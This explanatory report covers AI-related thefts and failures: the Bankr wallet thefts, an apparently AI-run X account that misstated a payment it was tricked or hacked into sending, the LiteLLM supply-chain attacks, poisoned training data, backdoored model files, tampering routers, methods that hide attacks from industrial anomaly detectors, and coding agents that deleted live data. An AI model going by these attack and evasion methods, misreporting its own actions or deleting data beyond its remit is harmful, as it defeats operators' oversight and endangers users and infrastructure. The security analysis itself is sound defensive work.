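### The second theft

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. The Merkle (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more, while the security firm SlowMist lists $440,000 in its database of thefts.

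The larger figure may overstate what the attacker took from Bankr's users. SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, found three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, according to Bitcoinist (2026). Some of that money could have come from other thefts, but the attacker could also have already moved some of the Bankr money elsewhere. The smaller figure is doubtful too. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from one wallet, which would leave only about $20,000 for the other thirteen.

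The cause is even less certain. SlowMist classes the theft as social engineering and describes a prompt injection that again passed through Grok. Yu based this on a reply from Bankr's X account, which blamed an interaction between Grok and the bot, and he wrote only that the attack seemed to target that interaction. Bankr's staff post announcements from that account, but the bot also uses it, so an LLM may have written the reply and could have repeated the explanation for the first theft.

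*The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the security firm QuillAudits, instead lists Bankr among thefts through compromised private keys. It gives no evidence, but several details fit this explanation. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ETH from his wallet, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and look for malware. This would be sensible advice if a thief had the keys, though a company that didn't yet know the cause might also give it as a precaution.

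The injection theory also has a gap, because SlowMist and The Merkle don't explain how a post by Grok could empty other people's wallets. Grok's post on 4 May moved money out of Grok's own wallet because Bankr matched the order to the account that posted it. Bankr had also said after the first theft that it was blocking Grok again. Stolen keys therefore seem more likely, although nobody has shown how one attacker got the keys to 14 wallets.

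Bankr promised further updates, but no detailed post-mortem seems to have appeared, and it is unclear whether the company has paid all the victims. The cause matters because a thief with a private key can sign payments using his own software, so the four controls would stop him only if the wallet itself enforced them.

Journalists may also be too quick to describe thefts as attacks on AI systems. The Merkle reported that Echo, which it called another AI platform, had suffered a similar attack a day earlier. SlowMist and QuillAudits attribute the Echo theft to a compromised key.

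### An agent that misreported its own loss

A theft in March 2025 shows why an agent's explanation is weak evidence. aixbt, an X account that comments on cryptocurrency and presents itself as an AI agent, lost about 55.5 ETH, then worth around $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the account said somebody had "baited" it into sending the money, but also gave the loss as only 30 ETH.

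A member of aixbt's team denied that anyone had tricked the agent. The team said a hacker got into a dashboard and used it to queue two replies that led to the payments. The account then stopped posting that it had been baited and promised better security after a move to new servers.

The team had an interest in blaming a break-in, since customers may forgive one more readily than an agent that strangers can persuade to give away its money. But the team's account is more specific than the agent's, and the agent got even the amount wrong. An LLM can write a plausible explanation of a loss without any record of what caused it. Investigators need logs showing who gave which command, and neither aixbt nor Bankr seems to have published them.

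Whichever version is right, aixbt's software sent a large payment to a stranger without an effective check. A spending limit would have reduced the loss, as long as the hacker could not change the limit from the same dashboard.

### Larger thefts from trading bots

The Bankr thefts were small for the cryptocurrency business. QuillAudits counted 28 breaches and $51.9 million in losses for May 2026, and its figure of $170,000 for Bankr is about 0.3% of that. Such totals are rough, since Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of May 2026* (2026) gives $68 million for just the twelve thefts over $1 million.

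Automated traders have lost far more than Bankr's users did, through faults that don't require an LLM. In June 2026 JaredFromSubway, a bot that makes money from the order in which a blockchain processes trades, lost about $15 million. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) explains that the bot accepted counterfeit tokens because the trades looked profitable, and failed to check permissions that let others withdraw its money. In 2024 thieves took $3 million from 11 users of Banana Gun, a trading bot operated through the messaging app Telegram. The Block's *Banana Gun promises to refund $3 million stolen from impacted users* reports that the developers suspected the component that received the Telegram messages. If they were right, the bot acted on messages that its users had not sent, as happened in the theft on 4 May.

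Bankr has expanded its agent's access to users' assets. EconoTimes' *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat* reports that since November 2026, eligible users have been able to link accounts at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and also trade stocks and futures through chat. Coinbase lets users set limits on the agent, so their protection will depend partly on the limits they choose.

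## The LiteLLM compromise and attacks on what AI systems are built from

EchoLeak and the first Bankr theft both began with a message to an LLM. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker instead tampers with software, data or models that developers get from other people. Attackers did this to LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to LLMs, in March and October 2026. Both times, they released a version that stole passwords and keys from the computers where it was installed.

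### Why LiteLLM was worth attacking

Every company that sells access to LLMs has its own format for requests and issues its own keys. LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. If the hospital wanted its assistant to use one company's model for letters and another's for scans, its programmers could write every request the same way and let LiteLLM translate. A company can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes on all its LLM requests and tracks their cost.

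To do this, LiteLLM needs the keys for every provider. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an analysis published by Mozilla.ai, notes that an attacker who compromises the library can reach every LLM credential in an organisation. The same computers often hold cloud logins and database passwords too, because AI applications need data.

Attackers could easily get into some LiteLLM gateways without a supply-chain attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable gateways, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no key.

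### The March attack

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that programmers use to find known security flaws in their software. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces Trivy's compromise to an automated task on GitHub that an attacker abused. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious version, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on, so projects that asked for an older version by its label got the malicious code too.

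LiteLLM's build process, the automated steps that test and package each new version, ran the security scanner Trivy. The attackers used the compromised scanner to steal a credential for publishing on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents this only as the developers' belief, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describe the attack the same way.

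On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a programmer who checked it there would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code searched each computer for cloud logins, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company. Version 1.82.7 had the code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could steal data even if no one used LiteLLM. Some victims had the library only because another package they used had installed it.

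Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. The malware might have gone undetected for longer if the package hadn't crashed.

The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks from the security scanner Trivy through JavaScript packages and another scanner, KICS, to LiteLLM. On 27 March, the attackers compromised telnyx, another Python package. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which the attackers used keys stolen from one project's developers to insert malicious code into the next project.

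### How many computers installed it

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes, Snyk says about three hours, and PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the time into stages. The first report arrived after 79 minutes, and PyPI took about 72 more to block the package.

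PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM's normal rate is around 1,700 a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The true share may be lower, because the normal rate is an average over the whole week and the attack fell on a Tuesday, when programmers are likely to install more than average.

The number of downloads also doesn't measure the number of victims. Automated systems often reinstall the same library many times a day, so one company could account for thousands of downloads. But a single download into a shared build system could expose the keys to dozens of projects.

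### The damage from the March attack

In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at around 2,500.

The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* warns against reading these figures as counts of breached companies. A file in the archive may show that a thief obtained a company's key without showing that he used it, and the company may have cancelled the key before he could. CloudSEK's 434,000 was a count of files, and Hudson Rock attributed only about 119,000 of the files in its archive to build systems, but OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a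 machine-written summary, describes an impact on 434,000 software pipelines.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. Mercor's confirmation doesn't establish how Lapsus$ got the data or whether the group had everything it claimed. Companies like Mercor hold their customers' training material and their workers' personal details, so a theft from one can harm people who don't use LiteLLM themselves.

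In August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports a police estimate that the whole campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations, with over 500,000 credentials stolen and remediation costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If that is right and the number of victims was not much higher than 1,000, the average organisation spent at least about $200,000. LiteLLM's share of the total is unknown.

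Most of this would be the cost of cleaning up. Even if nobody has used the stolen keys, a company that installed a malicious version has to replace every key the computer could reach and check whether the old ones were used. The cost could also rise long after the theft, because attackers can use the keys until somebody cancels them. Akamai reports that a ransomware group called Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which would give Vect ready-made access to companies.

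### The second attack in October

LiteLLM's developers responded to the March attack by isolating parts of the build process and adding stricter checks on releases. They also adopted a PyPI system called Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lasting publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly, so a stolen credential is useful only for a short time.

The October attacker took over the build process itself. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain how this happened:

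1. On 27 May a LiteLLM employee accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed a GitHub token, a kind of password, to propose changes to code. Their developers had given them one that belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account.
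3. With the owner's powers, the attacker ran tasks that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October he redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code. He then used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could together release a new version. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

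The table compares the two attacks. The times for October come from Help Net Security, and the download count comes from the security firm Wiz, as reported by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Where the attacker got in | Trivy, a tool made by others | LiteLLM's own agent system |
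| How the attacker published | Direct upload with a stolen credential | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Unaffected | Also malicious |

The October downloads came at about 470 a minute. Help Net Security cites a normal rate of 23 million a week, or almost 2,300 a minute, so only about a fifth of installations would have fetched the newest version. Users may have become more careful since March, but the figures come from different organisations and may not be comparable.

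Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach. Wiz thinks this fits LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI models on a stolen account and leave the victim with the bill. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Controls that could have reduced the damage

A programmer can pin a library by naming the exact version to install. Pinning protected the official LiteLLM container images in March. A lock file is stronger because it also records a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so the installer rejects an altered file. Neither helps a programmer who updates during the attack.

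PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out all three malicious versions, since PyPI blocked each of them in under three hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the programmer makes an exception for them. It works partly because other people install new versions sooner. In March, someone who had installed the package straight away raised the alarm. If everyone had waited three days, detection would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

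PyPI can shorten the attack for everyone by blocking packages faster. At the March download rate, blocking LiteLLM an hour earlier would have prevented about 47,000 downloads. PyPI automatically blocks a package once enough trusted people report it, as it did with telnyx. But the block has to wait for those reports, and telnyx stayed up for 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first one, longer than LiteLLM did.

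Digital signatures would not have prevented the October attack, because a signature shows that a release came from LiteLLM's own system, and the malicious release did. Cancelling the key in May would have closed the route the attacker used. Failing that, least privilege would have greatly reduced the harm, because an agent that proposes changes to a few projects doesn't need to control all of them.

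### Whether this was an AI vulnerability

In *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Woollacott quotes Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, who classes the March attack as a software supply-chain compromise. Michal seems right about the technique. The attack involved no model error, and the same method worked on telnyx and on security scanners. A company could have suffered the same theft through a library unrelated to AI, such as a charting library.

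However, the use of AI made the theft more valuable. A gateway to LLMs must hold keys, unlike a library for drawing charts. Access to AI models is also expensive enough to be worth stealing in itself. The October malware searched specifically for login files belonging to the coding agents Codex and Claude, among others. The attacker also got in through a system of agents that had far more power than they needed, although an ordinary program with the same token would have been just as dangerous.

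Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, warned after the March attack that malware could also plant files to manipulate the agents on a computer. This would combine a supply-chain attack with prompt injection, but neither LiteLLM attack is known to have done it.

Attackers targeted AI libraries before 2026. In December 2024 an attacker published malicious versions of Ultralytics YOLO11, a popular model for recognising objects in images. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that these versions installed a cryptocurrency miner. The victims lost computing power and electricity, though each victim's loss was probably small.

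### Poisoned training data

Other supply-chain attacks work only on AI. In the poisoning study described earlier, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

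This matters because an attacker can write 250 web pages far more easily than he can control a fixed share of the internet. But he must also get those pages into the training data, which developers filter. The study tested gibberish output, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless. It doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

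False facts in training text can do harm without a trigger phrase. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers replaced a small part of models' training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models made more harmful medical statements but did about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have no warning.

In both studies, the researchers experimented on models they had trained themselves. There seems to be no well-documented case of poisoned training data causing a loss, though such a case would be hard to recognise. If a model gives a patient bad advice, investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker planted the error or the model learned it from an honest mistake on the web.

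### Tampered model files

Most developers download a finished model instead of training one, and an attacker can tamper with the file in two ways. The first is to add a program to it. Files in some older formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when opened. A hospital that downloaded a model to sort its referral letters could have its passwords stolen as soon as it opened the file. This is ordinary malware, and newer formats that store only the model's parameters largely prevent it.

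The second way is to plant a backdoor by changing the model's parameters. A safer file format doesn't prevent this, because the file contains only numbers, as it should. A checksum can confirm that the hospital received the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest. Testing reveals the backdoor only if a test happens to trigger it.

Security researchers have found malicious files of the first kind on Hugging Face. But a given file may have had no victims, and there seems to be no well-documented case of one causing losses on the scale of the LiteLLM thefts. Altered parameters are known mainly from demonstrations.

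### Malicious routers

Some services, called routers, sell access to many companies' models through one account. They work much like a LiteLLM gateway, but a third party runs them. The connections from the agent to the router and from the router to the model are encrypted, but the router itself handles every message in readable form. It can copy any password in a request and alter the model's reply before passing it on.

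Altered replies are especially dangerous for agents. Suppose a programmer's agent queries a model for the command to install a library. The model returns the correct command, but the router replaces the library's name with the name of a malicious one, and the agent runs the altered command. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent this, because the router changes the command after the model returns it.

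In April 2026, researchers at the University of California reported that 9 of the 428 routers they tested, about 2%, injected code into replies. The share of customers at risk could be higher or lower, depending on how many used those 9 routers. The test may also have missed some malicious routers, because a router can handle requests from new accounts normally and attack only targets worth robbing.

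The test shows that some routers tamper with replies, so this threat is closer to causing actual losses than poisoned training data is. It doesn't show how much ordinary customers have lost. Model providers could sign their replies so that agents can detect changes. Until they do, a customer can avoid the risk by buying access directly from the provider, or reduce it by having separate software check each command before the agent runs it.

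## AI in power, water and factory control

The attacks described so far took data, money or computing power, but an attack on the computers that run a waterworks or a power station could also wreck machinery or injure people. These computers are called operational technology (OT), and their makers increasingly build AI into them. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on the risks, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary, but EU law will set binding requirements for some AI in critical infrastructure.

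There seems to be no public report of physical damage caused by an attack on an AI component in operational technology (OT). The evidence that such attacks could work comes from test plants and simulations, where researchers have hidden dangerous manipulations from AI detectors.

### How OT differs from office computing

A company that suspects a break-in can disconnect its mail server for a day, but a water utility can't easily switch off its pumps, because homes and hospitals would lose their supply. Office security staff often worry most about keeping information secret, while operational technology (OT) engineers usually care more about keeping the system running (availability). OT engineers may therefore put off a security update for months if installing it means stopping the plant.

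OT equipment also tends to be old. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) notes that industrial protocols typically have no authentication or encryption. An intruder who reaches the network can often send a command to a valve without a password, and control room operators can't tell a real sensor reading from a forged one.

Turning access to industrial control systems into serious damage takes engineering knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but few people would know which valve positions ruin a compressor.

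### What AI does at each level of a plant

Engineers often divide a plant's computers into levels, following a scheme called the Purdue model. The table gives the uses of AI that the agencies list for each level, with examples from a waterworks.

| Level | Example in a waterworks | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valve | Supplies readings for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that starts the pump when the tank is low | Small models detect anomalies and balance loads |
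| 2: supervision of one process | Screen showing the tanks and pumps | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: supervision of the site | Archive of past readings | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and accounts | LLMs and agents improve workflows, and models look for threats |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 predicts one thing, such as when a bearing will fail. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a model that changes a pump's speed can do damage before anyone notices, while a wrong maintenance prediction may only waste a bearing.

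### The risks and how they arise

An attacker who can alter a model's data can change its output without direct access to the model. False live readings can hide a fault, and false training data can train a detector to classify the fault as normal. A utility may also gather readings from the whole plant in one place to train a model, and an attacker who steals them could use them to plan a more precise attack.

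Some OT devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to function, which gives attackers another possible way in. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and allows no lasting connection back in. This works for a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, but not for an outside model that controls a pump, because its commands have to reach the plant.

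A model of a physical process becomes less accurate when the process changes. If a utility replaces a worn pump with a stronger one, the tank will fill faster than it did in the training data, and a detector may treat every refill as a fault. If engineers make the detector less sensitive to stop these false alarms, it may miss real faults.

Even an accurate detector can overload operators with alarms, because real faults are rare. Suppose a detector checks for faults every minute and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. That makes about 14 false alarms a day, or about 430 for every real fault if one occurs each month. Many would probably come in clusters and so interrupt operators less often, but operators could still learn to ignore the alarms.

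The agencies warn that manipulated AI could bypass safety measures. This could also happen without an attacker, for example if a plant requires an engineer to approve changes in water pressure but an optimisation model sends new settings straight to the controller.

Operators who rely on AI may also forget how to run the plant without it. In November 2023, hackers reached a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand, according to Hammer's blog post *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on official documents. Staff who had forgotten how to do that might have had to shut the station down.

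### The four principles and the warning about LLMs

CISA and its partners set out four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should learn its risks and how to check its output, for example against a separate temperature sensor or by listening to the machine.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets its targets beforehand, including 25% less downtime.
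3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. This includes deciding who is responsible for what, and testing the AI away from the live plant.
4. Embed safety and security practices. Operators should monitor the AI, keep records of its inputs and outputs, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The US National Security Agency helped write the guidance. NSA (2025) advises operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

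The agencies' firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). LLMs can produce plausible but false answers. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a safety system must always respond to the same danger in the same way.

It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. If an LLM summarises forty alarms for an operator and leaves out the important one, the operator still makes the decision, but the LLM has largely determined it. The agencies recommend keeping a person involved in critical decisions, but this helps only if that person has another source of information and enough time to act.

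### How false readings could hide an overflow

A hypothetical water tank overflows at 5 metres. Its level normally stays between 2 and 4 metres, and an AI detector has learned that range. An attacker gains control of the pump and of the readings sent to the control room. When the water is at 3 metres, he switches the pump on and leaves it running, while sending false readings that vary between 2 and 4 metres. If the water rises half a metre an hour, the tank overflows after four hours without an alarm.

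A better detector would compare the level reading with the flow into the tank and flag that a lot of water was going in while the reading hardly changed. The attacker would then have to falsify the flow reading as well.

A float switch set at 4.5 metres and wired directly to the pump's power supply would prevent the overflow whichever detector the utility used. After three hours, the rising water would lift the float, which would cut the power. False readings wouldn't affect the switch because it doesn't use them. It is a stop control, like a loss limit that a trading firm keeps outside its trading software.

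A float switch may do nothing if its signal passes through a hijacked controller, and the float can stick if nobody tests it. The switch also doesn't stop an attacker from draining the tank or adding too much chlorine, so each of those dangers needs its own protection.

According to a US Treasury account that Hammer cites, attackers made a real tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024 by simpler means. They guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas.

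### Experiments on evading detectors

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce a plant's normal readings. It reproduces abnormal readings badly, so the detector calculates the average squared error:

ε = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

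Here n is the number of sensors, xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, and x̂ᵢ is the network's reproduction of it. The detector raises an alarm when ε stays above a threshold. To avoid the alarm, an attacker needs false readings that the network can reproduce well.

The researchers assumed that the attacker was already inside the plant's network and could alter readings on their way to the control room. They tried three methods. The first replayed old recordings. In the second, the attacker used full knowledge of the detector to adjust readings, within their normal ranges, until the error was small enough to avoid detection. The third used a neural network, trained on recordings of normal operation, to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. For this method, the attacker needed to know only the detector's general type.

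The table shows the share of moments under attack that the detector flagged. The simulation had 43 sensors, and the test plant, a small water network in Singapore called WADI, had 82.

| Readings the attacker could alter | Method | Simulation | Test plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Full knowledge | 14% | 7% |
| All | Trained network | 14% | 31% |
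| Those from one controller | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those from one controller | Full knowledge | 34% | 12% |
| Those from one controller | Trained network | 34% | 36% |

Altering 4 of the test plant's 82 sensors cut detection from 68% to 12%. Replaying old recordings worked well when the attacker controlled every sensor. It barely worked on the test plant when the attacker controlled only one controller's readings, because the recordings no longer matched the other sensors.

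These figures may exaggerate the danger because they count moments rather than whole attacks. A detector that flags 12% of moments could still reveal most attacks if its alarms were spread among them, since an operator may need only one alarm. But the researchers also ran five manipulations on the live test plant, and the detector caught four of them when the readings were genuine and none when the readings were falsified to hide the attack. In this test the attacker could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network.

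An attacker with this much access could do damage whether or not a detector was running, but evading the detector gives them more time before someone intervenes. A skilled attacker could realistically get such access. The Stuxnet malware, for example, slowed nuclear centrifuges while reporting false readings to hide this.

Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors of other types, and three were vulnerable to much cruder attacks that used simple false signals. In some cases, repeating the same value reduced detection to zero, although a person looking at the readings could have noticed. The researchers traced the fourth detector's resistance to the physical properties it checked. The properties they studied included whether sensors agree with one another and whether readings change plausibly over time.

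### Newer work on training data and power grids

An attacker can also weaken a detector before it is in use. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant, mixed with recordings of attacks labelled as normal. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.

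The detector that scored highest on clean data, a neural network, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when the added recordings equaled 1% of the normal data. A simpler statistical method, principal component analysis, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.045, even with 10% added. A utility that chose its detector by its score on clean data could therefore pick one of the more fragile ones. The study used data from one plant, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

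CISA and its partners recommend continually updating models with new plant data to reduce errors. Updating corrects drift, but it also gives bad data repeated chances to get in. This can happen by accident too, if an engineer adds data from a past attack to the archive and forgets to label it.

One defence against poisoned training data is to reject sensor readings that break physical rules, such as readings that show a pump running with no flow. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found that forcing an attacker to obey such rules made poisoned data considerably less harmful. But on WADI, a water distribution testbed, the rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks, partly because the testbed didn't meter how much water consumers used.

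Missing measurements also limit detectors in power grids. A grid's control centre takes more readings than it needs and checks whether they agree. In a simplified model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the state determines the readings, and e is measurement noise. An attacker who knows H can choose a false change c and add Hc to the readings. They become H(x + c) + e, which is what the meters would show if the grid were in state x + c. The altered readings agree as well as the originals did, so the check does not detect the change.

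Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, found that this attack went undetected under all three kinds of observation they tried on a small simulated grid. They argue that detection depends more on what a system measures than on which model analyses the measurements. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid, which is hard to get. A version designed for the simplified model may also fail against the more realistic checks operators use.

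The researchers then tested a stronger attack on a larger simulated grid, against a detector that compared the estimated state with past patterns. The detector caught every attack that shifted the state by at least 0.05 degrees per step, but only 48% of those that shifted it by 0.02 degrees. A detector that looked for sudden changes caught 14% of the slower attacks.

Detectors are harder to fool in a power grid than in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can fool a model. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) found that standard methods for fooling image classifiers may fail against grid detectors, because false readings must obey physical laws and still cause the damage the attacker wants. Hoque and colleagues designed the grid attacks that escaped detection to fit the grid's physical model. Erba and Tippenhauer's constant readings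 broke physical laws but still worked, because the detectors had not reliably learned those laws.

### Why losses may be absent or hidden

Attackers may have had little reason to target industrial AI, because easier routes exist. The controller near Aliquippa reportedly still had its default password. The security firm Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations for the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery, according to Help Net Security. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by the security vendor Waterfall of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

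An attack on a detector could also go unrecognised, because a successful one would raise no alarm and would leave false readings in the archive. Investigators might blame a broken pump unless they had an independent record of water levels and flows.

In recent incidents, AI has mainly been a tool for attackers. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as a promising target, but the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into them. US agencies have also warned of attacks that use AI-generated malware against Siemens controllers, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

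AI could also give attackers the engineering knowledge that most of them lack. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that in tests by the security firm Frenos, the three best models produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems about 90% of the time. The tests used supplied information and simulated plants, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

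## Knight Capital's trading failure and coding agents that delete live data

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its own software. The software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight had no automatic control that could stop it. Nobody had attacked the firm, and the software used no trained model.

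Since 2025 several companies have given AI agents access to live systems, and the agents have deleted data or run up large bills. These losses were far smaller than Knight's. People disagree about whether to blame the agents or the people who gave them access.

### How one missed server caused the failure

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described Knight Capital's trading failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

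Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller orders for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders of 100 and stop once it had bought them all.

SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked, and nobody noticed that the move had broken it because the feature was no longer in use.

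In July 2012 Knight wrote code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code. This was safe only if every server had the new code, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. Knight did not require anyone to check his work.

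Seven servers handled the new orders correctly on 1 August. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

Knight could have found the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

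Once trading began, Knight's technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This left those servers running Power Peg, and they began to malfunction in the same way, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a faulty release. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

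### The size and speed of the loss

| | 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that Power Peg processed | 212 |
| Trades executed | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares Knight had bought and didn't want | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares Knight had sold and didn't own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Final loss | Over $460 million |

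The loss averages about $10.2 million a minute, but Knight probably lost some of the money later, when it sold the shares it had bought and bought back the ones it had sold. The growth of the unwanted positions is a better measure of the software's speed. They reached $6.65 billion in total, or about $148 million a minute, and Knight eventually lost about 7% of that total.

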